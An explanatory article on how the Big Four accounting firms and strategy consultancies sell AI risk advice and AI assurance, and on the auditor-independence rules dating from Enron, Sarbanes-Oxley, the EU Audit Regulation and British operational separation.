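# Management consultancies and accounting firms as shapers of corporate AI risk practice

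## What the firms sell as AI risk advice and AI assurance

A company that uses artificial intelligence can face losses, lawsuits and fines when a system discriminates, leaks data or gives wrong answers. Many companies buy outside help with those risks, often from firms that already advise their managers or audit their accounts. The best known are the Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit most large listed companies and also sell tax and consulting services. Each is a network of legally separate national firms that share a name and standards. Strategy consultancies, such as McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain, advise management and do not audit accounts.

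These firms carry the same frameworks (sets of principles, risk categories and controls) from client to client, so their influence extends beyond any single contract. The Big Four also offer to examine a company's AI governance and report on it to outsiders. That revives an old dispute in accounting over whether one firm should both help build something and vouch for it. The answer depends on what the advice and the assurance each consist of, and the firms' marketing does not always distinguish the two.

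### Where the revenue comes from

Each of the four firms earns more from advice than from audit. The table below draws on PwC's annual review, *Transform Today, Build Tomorrow* (2026), and on the annual results of EY (2025) and KPMG (2025). Deloitte's advisory figure comes from a survey of accountancy networks summarised in Pickard's *IAB World Survey 2026 key figures* (2026). EY's advisory figure combines revenue from its consulting line and EY-Parthenon, its strategy and deals business.

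| Network | Year to | Total | Advisory | Audit and assurance | Tax and legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | May 2025 | $70.5bn | $43.7bn (62%) | under $19.9bn | no global figure |
| PwC | June 2026 | $60.2bn | $25.8bn (43%) | $20.5bn (34%) | $13.8bn (23%) |
| EY | June 2025 | $53.2bn | $22.6bn (42%) | $17.9bn (34%) | $12.7bn (24%) |
| KPMG | September 2025 | $39.8bn | $16.4bn (41%) | $14.1bn (35%) | $9.3bn (23%) |

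Deloitte does not publish full revenue for every global line (Business Quarter, *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift*, 2026), so the table gives a ceiling based on Pickard's ranking. PwC led all networks in that ranking with $19.9bn from audit and assurance, so Deloitte must have earned less than that, or at most 28% of its revenue. Deloitte UK (2025) earned £969m of its £5.68bn revenue from audit and assurance, about 17%.

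Revenue has since grown to $74.5bn at Deloitte, in the year to May 2026, and to $57bn at EY, in its latest financial year, as Ward-Brennan reported in *EY global revenue hits $57bn* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026) reports that consulting accounts for "almost half" of revenue at EY, KPMG and PwC and nearly two-thirds at Deloitte. The Deloitte figure fits the table, but the figure for the other three is slightly high, since advisory work makes up 41% to 43% of revenue in their own accounts.

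Consulting is growing faster than audit at some firms but not others. At EY, assurance was the slowest-growing line in the latest year, at 3%, while EY-Parthenon grew by 7%. At KPMG, audit grew by 6.0% and advisory by 2.9%. Deloitte's audit and tax businesses also outgrew its consulting businesses in the year to May 2026.

These percentages do not cleanly separate advice from assurance work, because the firms' revenue lines can include both. PwC reports risk work under both advisory and assurance, and its assurance line also includes "accounting advisory offerings". Some of the $20.5bn that PwC reports as assurance revenue therefore came from advice, and audits alone brought in less than 34% of its revenue.

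### Advice and assurance on a lending model

Suppose a bank wants a machine-learning model to decide which loan applications to accept, and its managers hire a firm to help them govern it. The consultants interview the data scientists and discover that the team can retrain the model and start using the new version without anyone else checking it. They recommend that a risk officer sign off every new version before it goes live. This is a control, meaning a procedure that a company runs to prevent or detect a problem. The firm is doing advisory work, which means helping management to design, choose or improve something. The advice is intended only for management, which is free to ignore it.

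A year later the bank wants to sell a bundle of these loans. The buyer asks whether the sign-off rule works in practice, and has little reason to take the bank's word for it. So the bank engages a practitioner to test the control and report a conclusion on which the buyer can rely. This is assurance, and it involves three parties:

- the responsible party, here the bank's management, which answers for the model and its controls;
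- the practitioner, who gathers evidence and reaches the conclusion;
- the intended users, here the buyer of the loans and perhaps the bank's regulator.

Assurance makes different demands from advice because its intended users, such as the buyer of the loans, took no part in the work and cannot repeat the tests. The report's value to them depends on the practitioner's competence and independence, whereas a manager who receives poor advice can question the consultants and hire others. Independence means freedom from interests and relationships that would bias the practitioner, or would seem to an informed outsider to do so. If the firm that recommended the sign-off rule also tests it, the buyer has reason to wonder how hard the firm looked for faults in its own idea. Accountants call this a self-review threat.

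An assurance practitioner also needs criteria, the benchmarks for measuring the subject. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that accountants follow in many countries. Its general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, ISAE 3000, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. "The model treats applicants fairly" does not meet these requirements, because two competent practitioners could look at the same evidence and disagree. A usable criterion would be that approval rates for men and women with the same repayment record differ by no more than two percentage points.

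That precision narrows the report, and whoever chooses the criteria decides much of what it can reveal. The bank could meet the two-point limit and still turn away good borrowers from one part of the city. A clean conclusion would still be correct, because none of the criteria concerned where applicants live.

Auditors of financial statements take their criteria from accounting standards, but AI has no single equivalent. A company might choose ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a voluntary framework from a government agency, or its own internal policy. Kissin (2025) found in the Financial Times article *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that the depth of checking varied widely as a result. Some of what suppliers sold as "assurance" was light-touch advice, and some covered only compliance with one law.

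A practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough testing to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level, and words the conclusion positively, for example that the sign-off control operated effectively throughout the year. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and words the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to light to suggest that the control failed. Annual audits of company accounts give reasonable assurance, while reviews of half-year accounts usually give limited assurance. Neither is a guarantee, and a bank that advertises its lending model as "independently assured" hasn't told its customers which level of assurance it obtained or what criteria the model was assessed against.

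### The Big Four's offers

Three of the Big Four, Deloitte, EY and PwC, told the Financial Times that they were preparing AI assurance services, Kissin reported on 2 June 2025. The firms had already built a business assuring companies' environmental and social metrics, and they hoped their reputation for financial audits would again help them, this time in assuring products such as self-driving cars and cancer-detection programmes.

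PwC's American firm announced "Assurance for AI" the next day. PwC (2025) called it "first-to-market" and described itself as the first major professional services firm to offer such services. That can be true only among major professional services firms, since British government research had already counted hundreds of suppliers of AI assurance in the UK. PwC's Canadian firm followed on 17 June and its British firm on 22 July.

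The three announcements share a name and much of their wording, but they distinguish advice from assurance differently. PwC UK (2025) was the most exact. It offered "formal independent assurance over relevant AI controls", under professional standards such as the IAASB's, and said that this "complements, but is distinct from" its existing advisory services. The advisory services it listed were assessments of governance frameworks, tests of model accuracy and fairness, reviews of how clients source their data, and comparisons of clients' procedures with leading practice.

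Most of that list reappears in the American announcement, where PwC presents it as what its "AI assurance services" do for clients. The comparison with leading practice appears in almost the same words. So clients in New York and London could buy much the same review, as part of an assurance offer in New York and as advice in London. The American firm's phrase "independent assurance and other related services" could cover both, but the firm did not say which items on the list end in a formal conclusion. PwC Canada (2025) went further towards a single package, explaining that its "AI Trust services" bring together what it offers "to both our advisory and audit clients".

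A second difference is that the American and Canadian firms wrote about assurance over AI systems, while the British firm wrote about assurance over the controls around them. The British firm promised less, since a practitioner can confirm that the bank's risk officer signed off every version of the lending model without judging whether the model makes good lending decisions. Auditors are also more used to examining controls.

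KPMG added assurance to an existing suite of services, KPMG AI Trust, on 25 September 2025. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, listed four additions:

- risk assessments of AI models, with tests of controls and statistical tests of performance;
- model validation, which checks accuracy, assumptions and regulatory compliance;
- assessments of AI-related system changes that affect controls over financial reporting;
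- "AI assurance and attestation", which provides formal, independent assurance against defined standards.

Only the last is assurance in the strict sense. The standards KPMG named for it include SOC reports, which cover controls at companies that provide services to others, and FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services. Both were created for information systems in general, so meeting them shows more about a company's access, security and record-keeping than about whether an AI model's decisions are sound. KPMG's spokesmen for the launch were its vice chair of audit and its vice chair of advisory, Rob Fisher. Fisher spoke of "an integrated AI readiness and assurance approach", which combines preparing a client for examination and examining it in one programme.

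EY was the most guarded of the four. Its UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin in June 2025 that the firm was "still quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance on an AI model. Morgan's reasons were that an audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured went wrong, and that models that continue to take in data will not always react the same way to the same situation. The second reason applies to every offer described here, because a conclusion about a model can go out of date when the developer updates it, while the accounts for a past year do not change. However, Morgan was speaking of "complete assurance", which reasonable assurance has never meant. His remarks are a stronger objection to promises about how a model will behave than to a report on controls over a stated period.

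EY has since moved further into the technical side. It announced in its *Newsroom* a demonstration, using technology from the chipmaker NVIDIA, of controls over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and of evidence of what the agents executed. Building such controls is a different service from reporting on them to outsiders. In 2023, EY planned to spin off most of its advisory business as a public company, but the plan collapsed amid infighting. Under Janet Truncale, who became global chief executive in 2024, EY has instead promoted the benefits of keeping advice and audit together, according to The Irish Times' *EY revenue rises as AI consulting offsets slowdown in deal work* (2025).

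On 12 August 2026, Deloitte's American firm announced expanded "AI Controls and Assurance" services, which it promoted as "combining advisory and assurance services" across the life of an AI system (Deloitte, 2026). The services include help with setting up governance frameworks, redesigned controls, model validation, AI strategy and workshops on possible uses. They also include SOC reports and certifications, which are meant for outside readers. All of the services follow Deloitte's own Trustworthy AI framework.

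Deloitte cited its own survey to show the need for AI governance services. In the survey, 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them. The gap is plausible, but Deloitte sells services meant to close it, and the size of the gap depends on how "mature" is defined.

A network can sell advice and assurance to different clients, and its policies may require that separation, so offering both does not mean that the same team vouches for its own advice. PwC tells its member firms to treat assurance "over the results of other services the PwC firm has provided" as a threat to independence. A firm that cannot reduce the threat to an acceptable level must decline the work. The marketing therefore describes what a firm can supply to the market as a whole, and a particular client may be able to buy only part of it. How much a client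 can buy depends on the independence rules and on who decides what level of threat is acceptable.

The firms also sell a newer product called managed services, in which they take over whole functions for a client, such as a bank's checks against money laundering, and run them with AI agents that they have built and tested themselves. Bloomberg Government reported that PwC wants this to bring in 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue, and that KPMG is aiming for 15% to 20% of its US consulting fees. The contracts run for several years and often bundle advisory, tax and assurance work. "You become part of the fabric of their operation," said Laurie Hollingworth, who leads the service for EY in the Americas. In the lending example, the firm would then be operating the model as well as advising on it, which is a closer tie than a report with recommendations. Some of the firms also have partnerships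 with AI developers, such as KPMG's with OpenAI, described in Umesh's *KPMG, OpenAI partner to develop AI‑native enterprise systems* (2026).

### The consultancies and the specialists

McKinsey, BCG and Accenture compete with the Big Four for AI risk advisory work. McKinsey sells AI projects through QuantumBlack, its AI arm, and advises boards and executives on their risks. BCG has a responsible AI practice, and its technology unit, BCG X, has released ARTKIT, a free toolkit for testing generative AI systems for failures before launch. Accenture, more a technology services company than a strategy firm, designs, builds and often runs clients' systems, with AI governance as one part of the job.

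None of the three audits company accounts, so auditor independence rules do not limit what they can sell. They can recommend a framework, install it and stay to operate it, but they do not provide an accountant's report to third parties. If the buyer of the bank's loans wants a conclusion under the auditing profession's standards, McKinsey's client has to get it elsewhere, quite possibly from one of the Big Four.

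Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on what is counted. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology produced the most careful national figure in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The report identified 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists, and estimated that they contributed about £1bn a year in gross value added, roughly their sales minus what they buy from other businesses. The department thought the figure could pass £6.5bn by 2035 if government and industry removed barriers to growth.

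The department uses "assurance" much more broadly than an accountant would. Its definition includes risk assessments, impact assessments and performance testing, much of which is advisory work in the sense used here. AI developers also provide most of the supply, as Kissin pointed out, and they are not independent when they test their own products. Reports by independent practitioners for outside users can therefore make up only a fraction of the £1bn.

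The firms disclose little about how much they earn from AI assurance. PwC reports that growth is "accelerating particularly rapidly" in new areas of assurance, including AI, but gives no figure. EY's sales of AI services rose by nearly 50% in its latest financial year, according to Ward-Brennan, but the category is broad enough to include projects that have little to do with risk. Formal AI assurance is probably still very small compared with the $220bn that the Big Four earn together. Demand in Britain is strongest in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already answer to strict regulators.

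The specialists are much smaller than the Big Four, and what they sell varies. Credo AI, an American company, sells software that companies use to track their AI systems and the rules that apply to them. BABL AI audits algorithms, including hiring tools that fall under a New York City law on bias audits. Schellman, an American accounting firm, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Holistic AI, which began in London, has sold both governance software and bias audits, so the overlap between helping clients and judging them also exists outside the accounting networks.

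## What changed after Enron and what did not

The rules on what an accounting firm may sell to a company it audits date largely from the collapse of Enron. The Houston energy company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, weeks after admitting that its accounts had been wrong for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the Big Five accounting firms, had also worked for Enron as a consultant. Within eight months, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted what auditors can sell to their audit clients but left them free to advise other companies.

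### Andersen's work for Enron

Andersen audited Enron from the merger that created the company in 1985 until Enron dismissed the firm in January 2002, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, filed in a disciplinary case against seven accountants. Andersen gave a clean opinion on Enron's accounts for each year from 1997 to 2000. In November 2001 Enron restated all four years, which cut total profit by $405m and added between $561m and $711m to its debt in each year.

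Much of that correction concerned an entity called Chewco. Accounting rules at the time let Enron keep such an entity's debts off its balance sheet only if Enron did not control it and independent investors supplied at least 3% of its capital and kept that money at risk. Chewco had paid $383m for a stake in an Enron investment partnership, so it needed $11.49m of independent money. The Texas board alleged that reserve accounts funded by the partnership protected about $6.6m of this sum. The investors' money was therefore not all at risk, and an Enron employee controlled Chewco. Either was reason enough for Enron to count Chewco's debts as its own.

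Andersen also advised on deals of this kind. A U.S. Senate investigation (2002) cited bills of $5.7m for advice on Chewco and on the LJM partnerships, which Enron's finance chief ran. It cited another $1.3m for work on the Raptors, entities meant to shield Enron's profits from falls in the value of its investments. Andersen's auditors then had to judge the accounting for deals their colleagues had helped design, a clear case of the self-review threat. Andersen did internal audit work for Enron too. Enron called the combined services "an integrated audit", and most directors regarded the arrangement as an advantage.

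Enron paid Andersen about $52m in 2000, about $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting. Consulting fees had overtaken audit fees for the first time the year before. The Justice Department's brief *Arthur Anderson LLP v. United States* (2004) gives a higher total for 2000, about $58m, without dividing it between audit and other work.

There were signs that Andersen gave way to its client. Prosecutors said the firm removed a senior accountant from his Enron role after Enron disagreed with his advice. They also said it let Enron combine the results of the four Raptors to hide losses in some of them, a method that Andersen's technical experts considered a clear breach of accounting rules. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, denied that Enron's fees had compromised the firm's independence. In testimony reported by CFO magazine, he compared the $25m audit fee with those paid by General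 Electric and Citigroup, and said Enron had withheld key information about Chewco.

The Enron case cannot show how much the consulting mattered. Andersen stood to lose both its audit fee and its consulting fee if it angered Enron's managers, and the audit fee alone, at $25m a year, was a strong incentive to avoid that. Researchers have had to compare many companies to isolate the effect of non-audit fees.

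Andersen's collapse followed from its shredding of documents. In October 2001, as an inquiry by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), became likely, the firm's managers told staff to follow a long-ignored policy on destroying documents. The shredding continued until 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena. A Houston jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice on 15 June 2002, and the firm told the SEC (2002) that it would stop practising before the commission by the end of August. It also gave up its licences in all 50 states. Andersen's lawyer expected only 16 of its 1,700 American partners to remain by October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*.

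The Supreme Court reversed Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005 because the trial judge had not told the jury that the crime required people to be conscious of wrongdoing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains. A law review article, *Auditor Independence*, describes Andersen as "exonerated", which overstates the ruling. The court ruled on the jury instructions and did not consider the quality of the audits or whether the consulting fees had created a conflict of interest.

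### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), usually called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, applies to companies with publicly traded securities. Section 201 makes it unlawful for a firm to provide these services to a company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping and other work on the company's accounting records or financial statements;
- design and installation of financial information systems;
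- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions;
- actuarial services;
- outsourced internal audit;
- management functions and human resources;
- broker-dealer, investment adviser and investment banking services;
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

A ninth item lets the new audit regulator add to the list. The SEC had already restricted most of these services in November 2000, but with wide exceptions. For example, an auditor could still do up to 40% of a large client's internal audit work. The Act removed that exception, so Andersen could not have sold Enron an "integrated audit" under it. However, the list does not name advice on how to structure a deal, which is the work Andersen billed for on Chewco and the Raptors. Whether an auditor can sell a service outside the list depends largely on the SEC's general principle that auditors should not audit their own firm's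 work, and on the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor.

Section 202 requires that committee to approve the auditor's services in advance, including tax advice and any other non-audit service the Act permits. The company must tell investors about the non-audit services the committee has approved. Small jobs that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the outset are exempt from advance approval if they total no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year and the committee approves them before the audit ends. For Enron, which paid its auditor $52m, the limit would have been $2.6m.

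An audit committee's approval means little if its members depend on management, so section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars them from taking consulting fees from the company. It also makes the committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Enron had paid Lord Wakeham, a member of its audit committee, $72,000 for consulting in 2000. Senate investigators found that, apart from rare contacts by the chairman, committee members had never contacted Andersen about Enron outside official meetings.

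Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an audit's lead partner and reviewing partner to step down after five consecutive years, and SEC rules then bar them from returning to that audit for another five. The audit firm can stay indefinitely. Don Moore and Max Bazerman, two business school professors, wrote in Fortune in 2012 that the draft Act had required companies to change audit firms, until heavy lobbying by the accounting firms reduced this to a change of partner. They had testified alongside a corporation that opposed reform and had used the same audit firm for 129 years. The final Act ordered a study of firm rotation instead of requiring it.

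Section 206 sets a cooling-off period for auditors who go to work for their clients. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the year before the current audit began. The rule does not cover more junior jobs. It would not have applied to Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had left Andersen about ten years before the collapse.

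The Act also ended the profession's control over its own discipline by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget, and public companies contribute to that budget in proportion to their market value. As amended, the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) allows the board to revoke a firm's registration or fine it up to $15m per violation, before adjustments for inflation, for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct. Losing registration would end a firm's public-company audit business, while the fine is small next to the revenue of any of the Big Four.

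The Act also gave the firms new work. Section 404 requires larger public companies to have an auditor report on their controls over financial reporting. Cunningham (2025), a law professor, told a congressional subcommittee in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that the Act had created "very lucrative" business to replace the consulting revenue it took away. Cunningham was arguing for lighter requirements and so had reason to stress their cost, but compliance costs were large in the first years, averaging $7.3m for bigger companies. Section 404 also made the testing of controls a standard product for audit firms, and PwC's British firm now offers it for controls over AI.

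### Which clients the ban covers

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits an accounting firm from selling the listed services only to companies it audits. A firm that audits one bank can't design that bank's financial systems, but it can design them for another bank, whose auditor can do the same for the first. The Act did not require any firm to sell its consulting arm, although many people believe it split auditing from consulting.

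The ban therefore makes a firm choose whether to be each company's auditor or its unrestricted adviser. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Separating Auditing from Consulting* describes a theoretical model by Henry Friedman and Lucas Mahieux, with three client companies, two audit firms of different quality and one pure consultancy. If firms can't sell consulting to their audit clients, the better auditor may prefer to audit only the riskiest company and sell consulting to the other two. The company with the middle level of risk then gets the weaker auditor, which may save it money or leave it with a poorer audit than it needs. A ban can raise or lower average audit quality, depending on costs and on how much consulting the companies want. The model only shows what is possible, but it explains why a partial ban can affect more than the services it prohibits.

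Auditors can still sell some other services to their audit clients, including tax work, audits of pension plans and audits of business units that a client plans to sell. Non-audit services made up 18% of what American public companies paid their auditors in 2021, according to figures cited in *Auditor Independence*. At Enron in 2000, the share was 52%. Enron is a poor benchmark for the whole market because it was a single company and among Andersen's largest clients, but auditors of listed companies can no longer easily sell that much consulting to the companies they audit.

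Firms have also broken the rules. In 2019 the SEC alleged that PwC had provided prohibited services to 15 audit clients across 19 engagements, and had presented some of those services as audit work. PwC paid $7.9m to settle. The SEC loosened parts of its independence rules in 2020, and US regulators now plan further revisions.

### The European fee cap

The European Union's Audit Regulation of 2014, which has applied since June 2016, went further than the American rules. It covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Its list of prohibited services is longer than the American one and includes most tax advice, although member states can allow some tax and valuation work that has little effect on the accounts. An auditor may not design a client's internal controls or risk management procedures for financial information during the audited period or in the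 year before it. The regulation also requires companies to change audit firms periodically, a kind of requirement that Congress dropped in 2002. The limit is normally ten years, though member states can extend it to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender.

The Regulation also caps what an auditor can earn from the non-audit services it may still sell to an audit client. Once a firm has sold such services to a client for three consecutive years, its fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If the client paid €9m, €10m and €11m for the three audits, the average is €10m, so the firm can charge up to €7m for permitted non-audit services in the fourth year.

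In 2000, Enron's consulting bill was 108% of its audit bill. With an average audit fee of $25m, Europe's 70% cap would have allowed $17.5m of consulting, and its list of banned services would have ruled out some of the consulting Enron bought, regardless of the fee. A firm at the cap still earns about 41% of its total fees from a client through non-audit work (€7m out of €17m), more than twice the American average for 2021.

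The cap does not cover services that national or EU law requires the auditor to perform. It also does not cover fees paid to other members of the auditor's network, because it applies only to the firm that carries out the audit. A German company audited by KPMG's German firm can therefore buy permitted advice from KPMG's French firm without the fees counting towards the cap. The list of prohibited services, however, applies to the whole network, with some differences for work outside the EU.

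### Britain's separate audit practices

Britain inherited the European rules and added to them. The immediate cause was the collapse in January 2018 of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing group. KPMG had audited Carillion for 19 years and had never qualified its opinion. In April 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the Big Four run their audit and advisory businesses separately. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published principles for doing so in July 2020 and gave the firms until June 2024 to comply.

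Under this "operational separation", each firm's audit practice has its own accounts and a board with a majority of independent members. Audit partners should not persistently share more profit than the audit practice earns. When the practice uses a tax or valuation specialist from another part of the firm, it pays a market price. These rules are meant to stop audit partners from gaining when their colleagues sell advice, and to show whether audits cover their own costs.

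Auditing and consulting still share one partnership and one brand. The FRC had no legal power to force a break-up, and the Big Four adopted its principles by agreement. The non-audit side of Deloitte's British firm, for example, can still sell advice to companies the firm doesn't audit.

In 2020, the FRC tightened its ethical standard for auditors of public-interest entities. It replaced the list of prohibited services with a list of permitted ones, most of them required by law or closely linked to the audit. A British auditor of a listed company therefore cannot sell that company a new kind of service, such as advice on governing AI, unless it fits an item on the list. In the United States, by contrast, a service that no rule prohibits needs only the audit committee's approval.

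### Consulting arms sold and rebuilt

The belief that the Act split the firms probably comes from sales around the same time. Four of the Big Five parted with their main consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, and the fifth planned to.

| Firm | Exit from consulting | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen | Andersen Consulting broke away in 2000 after arbitration and became Accenture | Built a new consulting practice, which ended with the firm in 2002 |
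| EY | Sold its consulting arm to Cap Gemini in 2000 for about $11bn | Bought the Parthenon Group in 2014 |
| KPMG | Floated KPMG Consulting, later BearingPoint, in 2001 | Bought the outsourcing adviser EquaTerra in 2011 |
| PwC | Sold its consulting arm to IBM in 2002 for $3.5bn | Bought Diamond in 2010 and Booz & Company in 2014 |
| Deloitte | Announced a separation in 2002 and cancelled it in 2003 | Bought Monitor Group in 2013 |

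Three of the four exits came before Enron failed. The SEC had been pressing the firms over conflicts of interest since the late 1990s, and technology consulting needed more capital than a partnership could easily raise. At Andersen, the consultants also resented sharing their profits with the auditors. IBM and PwC announced their deal on 30 July 2002, the day President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so they had negotiated it before the Act became law. Andersen's history shows that a separation achieves little by itself, since Enron paid $27m for consulting in 2000 to the accounting firm that Andersen Consulting was leaving.

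The accounting firms that sold their consulting businesses had agreed not to compete with the buyers for some years, and they returned to consulting when those agreements expired. Audit was growing slowly, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act left them a large market in advising companies that other firms audited. Deloitte, which had kept its consultants, is now the largest of the Big Four and the most dependent on advisory work.

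Consulting grew from 40% of Big Four revenue soon after the Act to 70% in 2017, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. The 70% looks too high for consulting in the usual sense. Advisory work now brings in less than half of revenue at every firm but Deloitte, and the other three reach about two-thirds only if tax and legal services are included. The 70% therefore probably covers everything except audit, and the 40% may not be measured the same way. Consulting's share clearly grew, but these figures don't establish by how much.

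### Project Everest

EY came closest to a full split. In 2022, twenty years after the Act, its leaders proposed for commercial reasons to separate the network into two businesses, a plan named Project Everest. One business would keep the audits and some tax specialists. The other would take the consultants and most of the tax practice, and sell shares to the public.

EY wanted to split off its consulting business mainly because independence rules were losing it business. It audited Amazon, Alphabet and Salesforce, among other technology companies, so its consultants could not form the close commercial partnerships with them that rivals such as Accenture could. A separate consulting company could have done so. The partners also stood to gain financially. Under the plan, the new company would borrow and sell shares, audit partners would receive cash payments worth several times their annual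 pay, and consulting partners would receive shares.

The plan failed over how to divide the firm. Auditing a multinational company requires tax specialists who can check its tax liabilities, and senior partners in the American firm wanted the audit business to keep more of these specialists. Each tax partner who stayed with the auditors would have made the consulting company smaller and less attractive to investors. The American partners also worried whether the audit business could support itself and pay retired partners' pensions. Higher interest rates and weaker share prices had made the borrowing more expensive and the share sale less promising.

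EY's legal structure allowed the disagreement to end the planned split. The global leadership could propose a split, but each national firm's partners had to vote on it, and the American firm brought in about 40% of the network's revenue. In April 2023 the American firm's executive committee decided not to proceed, and EY stopped work on the plan before the partners voted. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC had already said they would keep their audit and advisory businesses together.

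## The firms' case for offering both advice and assurance

While EY was considering its split, Deloitte's global chief executive told partners in a video that the firm's success rested on keeping its expertise "together under one Deloitte umbrella". Accountants call this the multidisciplinary model, in which one brand sells both audits and other services. The firms have had to defend it again in Australia, where scandals at PwC and KPMG led the Treasury to ask in mid-2026 whether audit and consulting should be in separate companies. KPMG's Australian firm replied that such a split would pose an "untenable" risk to audit quality (Santhebennur, 2026, *Structural separation an 'untenable' risk to audit quality*). EY's regional chief executive, David Larocca, was more accommodating and supported many of the Treasury's options.

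The firms and their professional bodies argue that people who build AI governance know where it fails, that accountants already answer to standards and regulators, that existing rules keep firms from judging their own work, and that demand for assurance is growing faster than the supply of people able to provide it. Evidence could settle the claims about knowledge and supply, and could show whether professional oversight produces better AI assurance. Evidence alone could not settle the claim about existing rules, because it also depends on how much risk of bias the public should accept.

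### What advisers learn from building AI governance

Gareth James, a partner at EY, told a London conference in May 2025 that anyone who assures an AI system should have used such systems and helped to build them. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) hosted the conference and reported the discussion in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025).

The bank's lending model shows how such experience could help. A consultant who has worked inside several banks may have seen data scientists avoid a sign-off rule by labelling a new model version as a minor update. When testing the rule at another bank, that person would check whether the updates labelled minor really were. Someone who had only read the policy might sample the versions labelled as new, find a signature on each and conclude that the control worked.

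The professional accounting bodies developed this argument for financial audits. *Audit quality in a multidisciplinary firm*, published by CA ANZ and ACCA with the International Federation of Accountants, argues that specialists keep their skills by working on many projects besides audits. It cites a sample of audits by large networks, about 90% of which used at least one specialist, such as an actuary or a computer scientist. Those audits used five specialists on average, and the audit firms employed nearly all of them. Britain's competition authority estimated that experts contribute 10% to 20% of the audit of a large listed company. An audit-only firm would have to keep these people on staff with less varied work or hire them from outside.

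AI assurance may depend even more on specialists. Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change, an American AI governance organisation, told the ICAEW conference that anyone assessing an AI system's performance needs to be a data scientist.

However, James's example weakens the case for advising clients. EY's staff gain experience through Client Zero, a programme in which the firm tests AI on its own systems before offering it to clients. An assurance firm with no consulting business could do the same, or recruit engineers who had built models at banks. CA ANZ and ACCA would answer that specialists need experience with a wide range of clients, and that in-house experts work more consistently and protect confidential information better. Auditing also provides some of that range. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents American public company auditors, says assurance is valuable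 because audit partners see many industries, and they would still do so if audit and consulting were split.

Researchers could test the argument by planting faults in an AI system and checking whether teams with advisory experience find more of them than teams without it. This would measure what the teams know, but not whether they would report a fault in a control that their own firm had designed.

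### Standards, regulators and liability

The second argument compares accountants with the start-ups and technology consultancies that also sell AI assurance. The Center for Audit Quality's *Building Trust in AI* (2025) says independence, professional standards and expertise in evaluating controls distinguish public company auditors. Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main American accounting body, similarly stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that accountants follow definite standards for planning and carrying out the work. Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who works on AI assurance, said finance had spent more than 200 years developing its approach to assurance. Cankett argued in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that much of this approach, including rules on quality control and conflicts of interest, could carry over to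 AI.

Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* cites a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, which noted that some services sold as assurance come from providers that may not follow the same standards. CalCPA's *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026) raises this point with California lawmakers, asking them to build on the accounting profession's framework and not to admit providers without comparable independence, standards and oversight.

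The large firms also have more to lose from a careless report than a start-up, which can close. A Big Four firm risks its licences and its audit business, and Andersen lost both. EY gave fear of liability as one reason for not promising complete assurance on AI models. Clients can also punish a firm before any court does. In August 2026, the Australian bank Macquarie decided to drop KPMG amid the fallout from the firm's scandal (Choudhury, 2026, *KPMG 'disappointed' by Macquarie's decision to drop firm*).

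But that scandal is also the best objection to this argument. A whistleblower alleged that KPMG had shared confidential company information with potential clients while bidding for audit work. PwC's Australian firm had earlier used confidential government tax plans to win clients. Both firms already had the ethics codes and quality systems that start-ups are said to lack. KPMG's *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* calls the public scrutiny "understandable" and says the matter reinforced the need for a culture of integrity, effective oversight and strong risk management.

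American auditors can point to better inspection results. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Insider* (2026) reports that US inspectors found serious deficiencies in an average of 13% of the audits they reviewed at six large firms in 2025, down from 26% a year earlier. The centre's *What the 2025 Institutional Investor Survey Says About Trust* (2026) reports that over 95% of the institutional investors surveyed said regulatory oversight raises their confidence in audits, and 35% were concerned about auditors' independence from company management.

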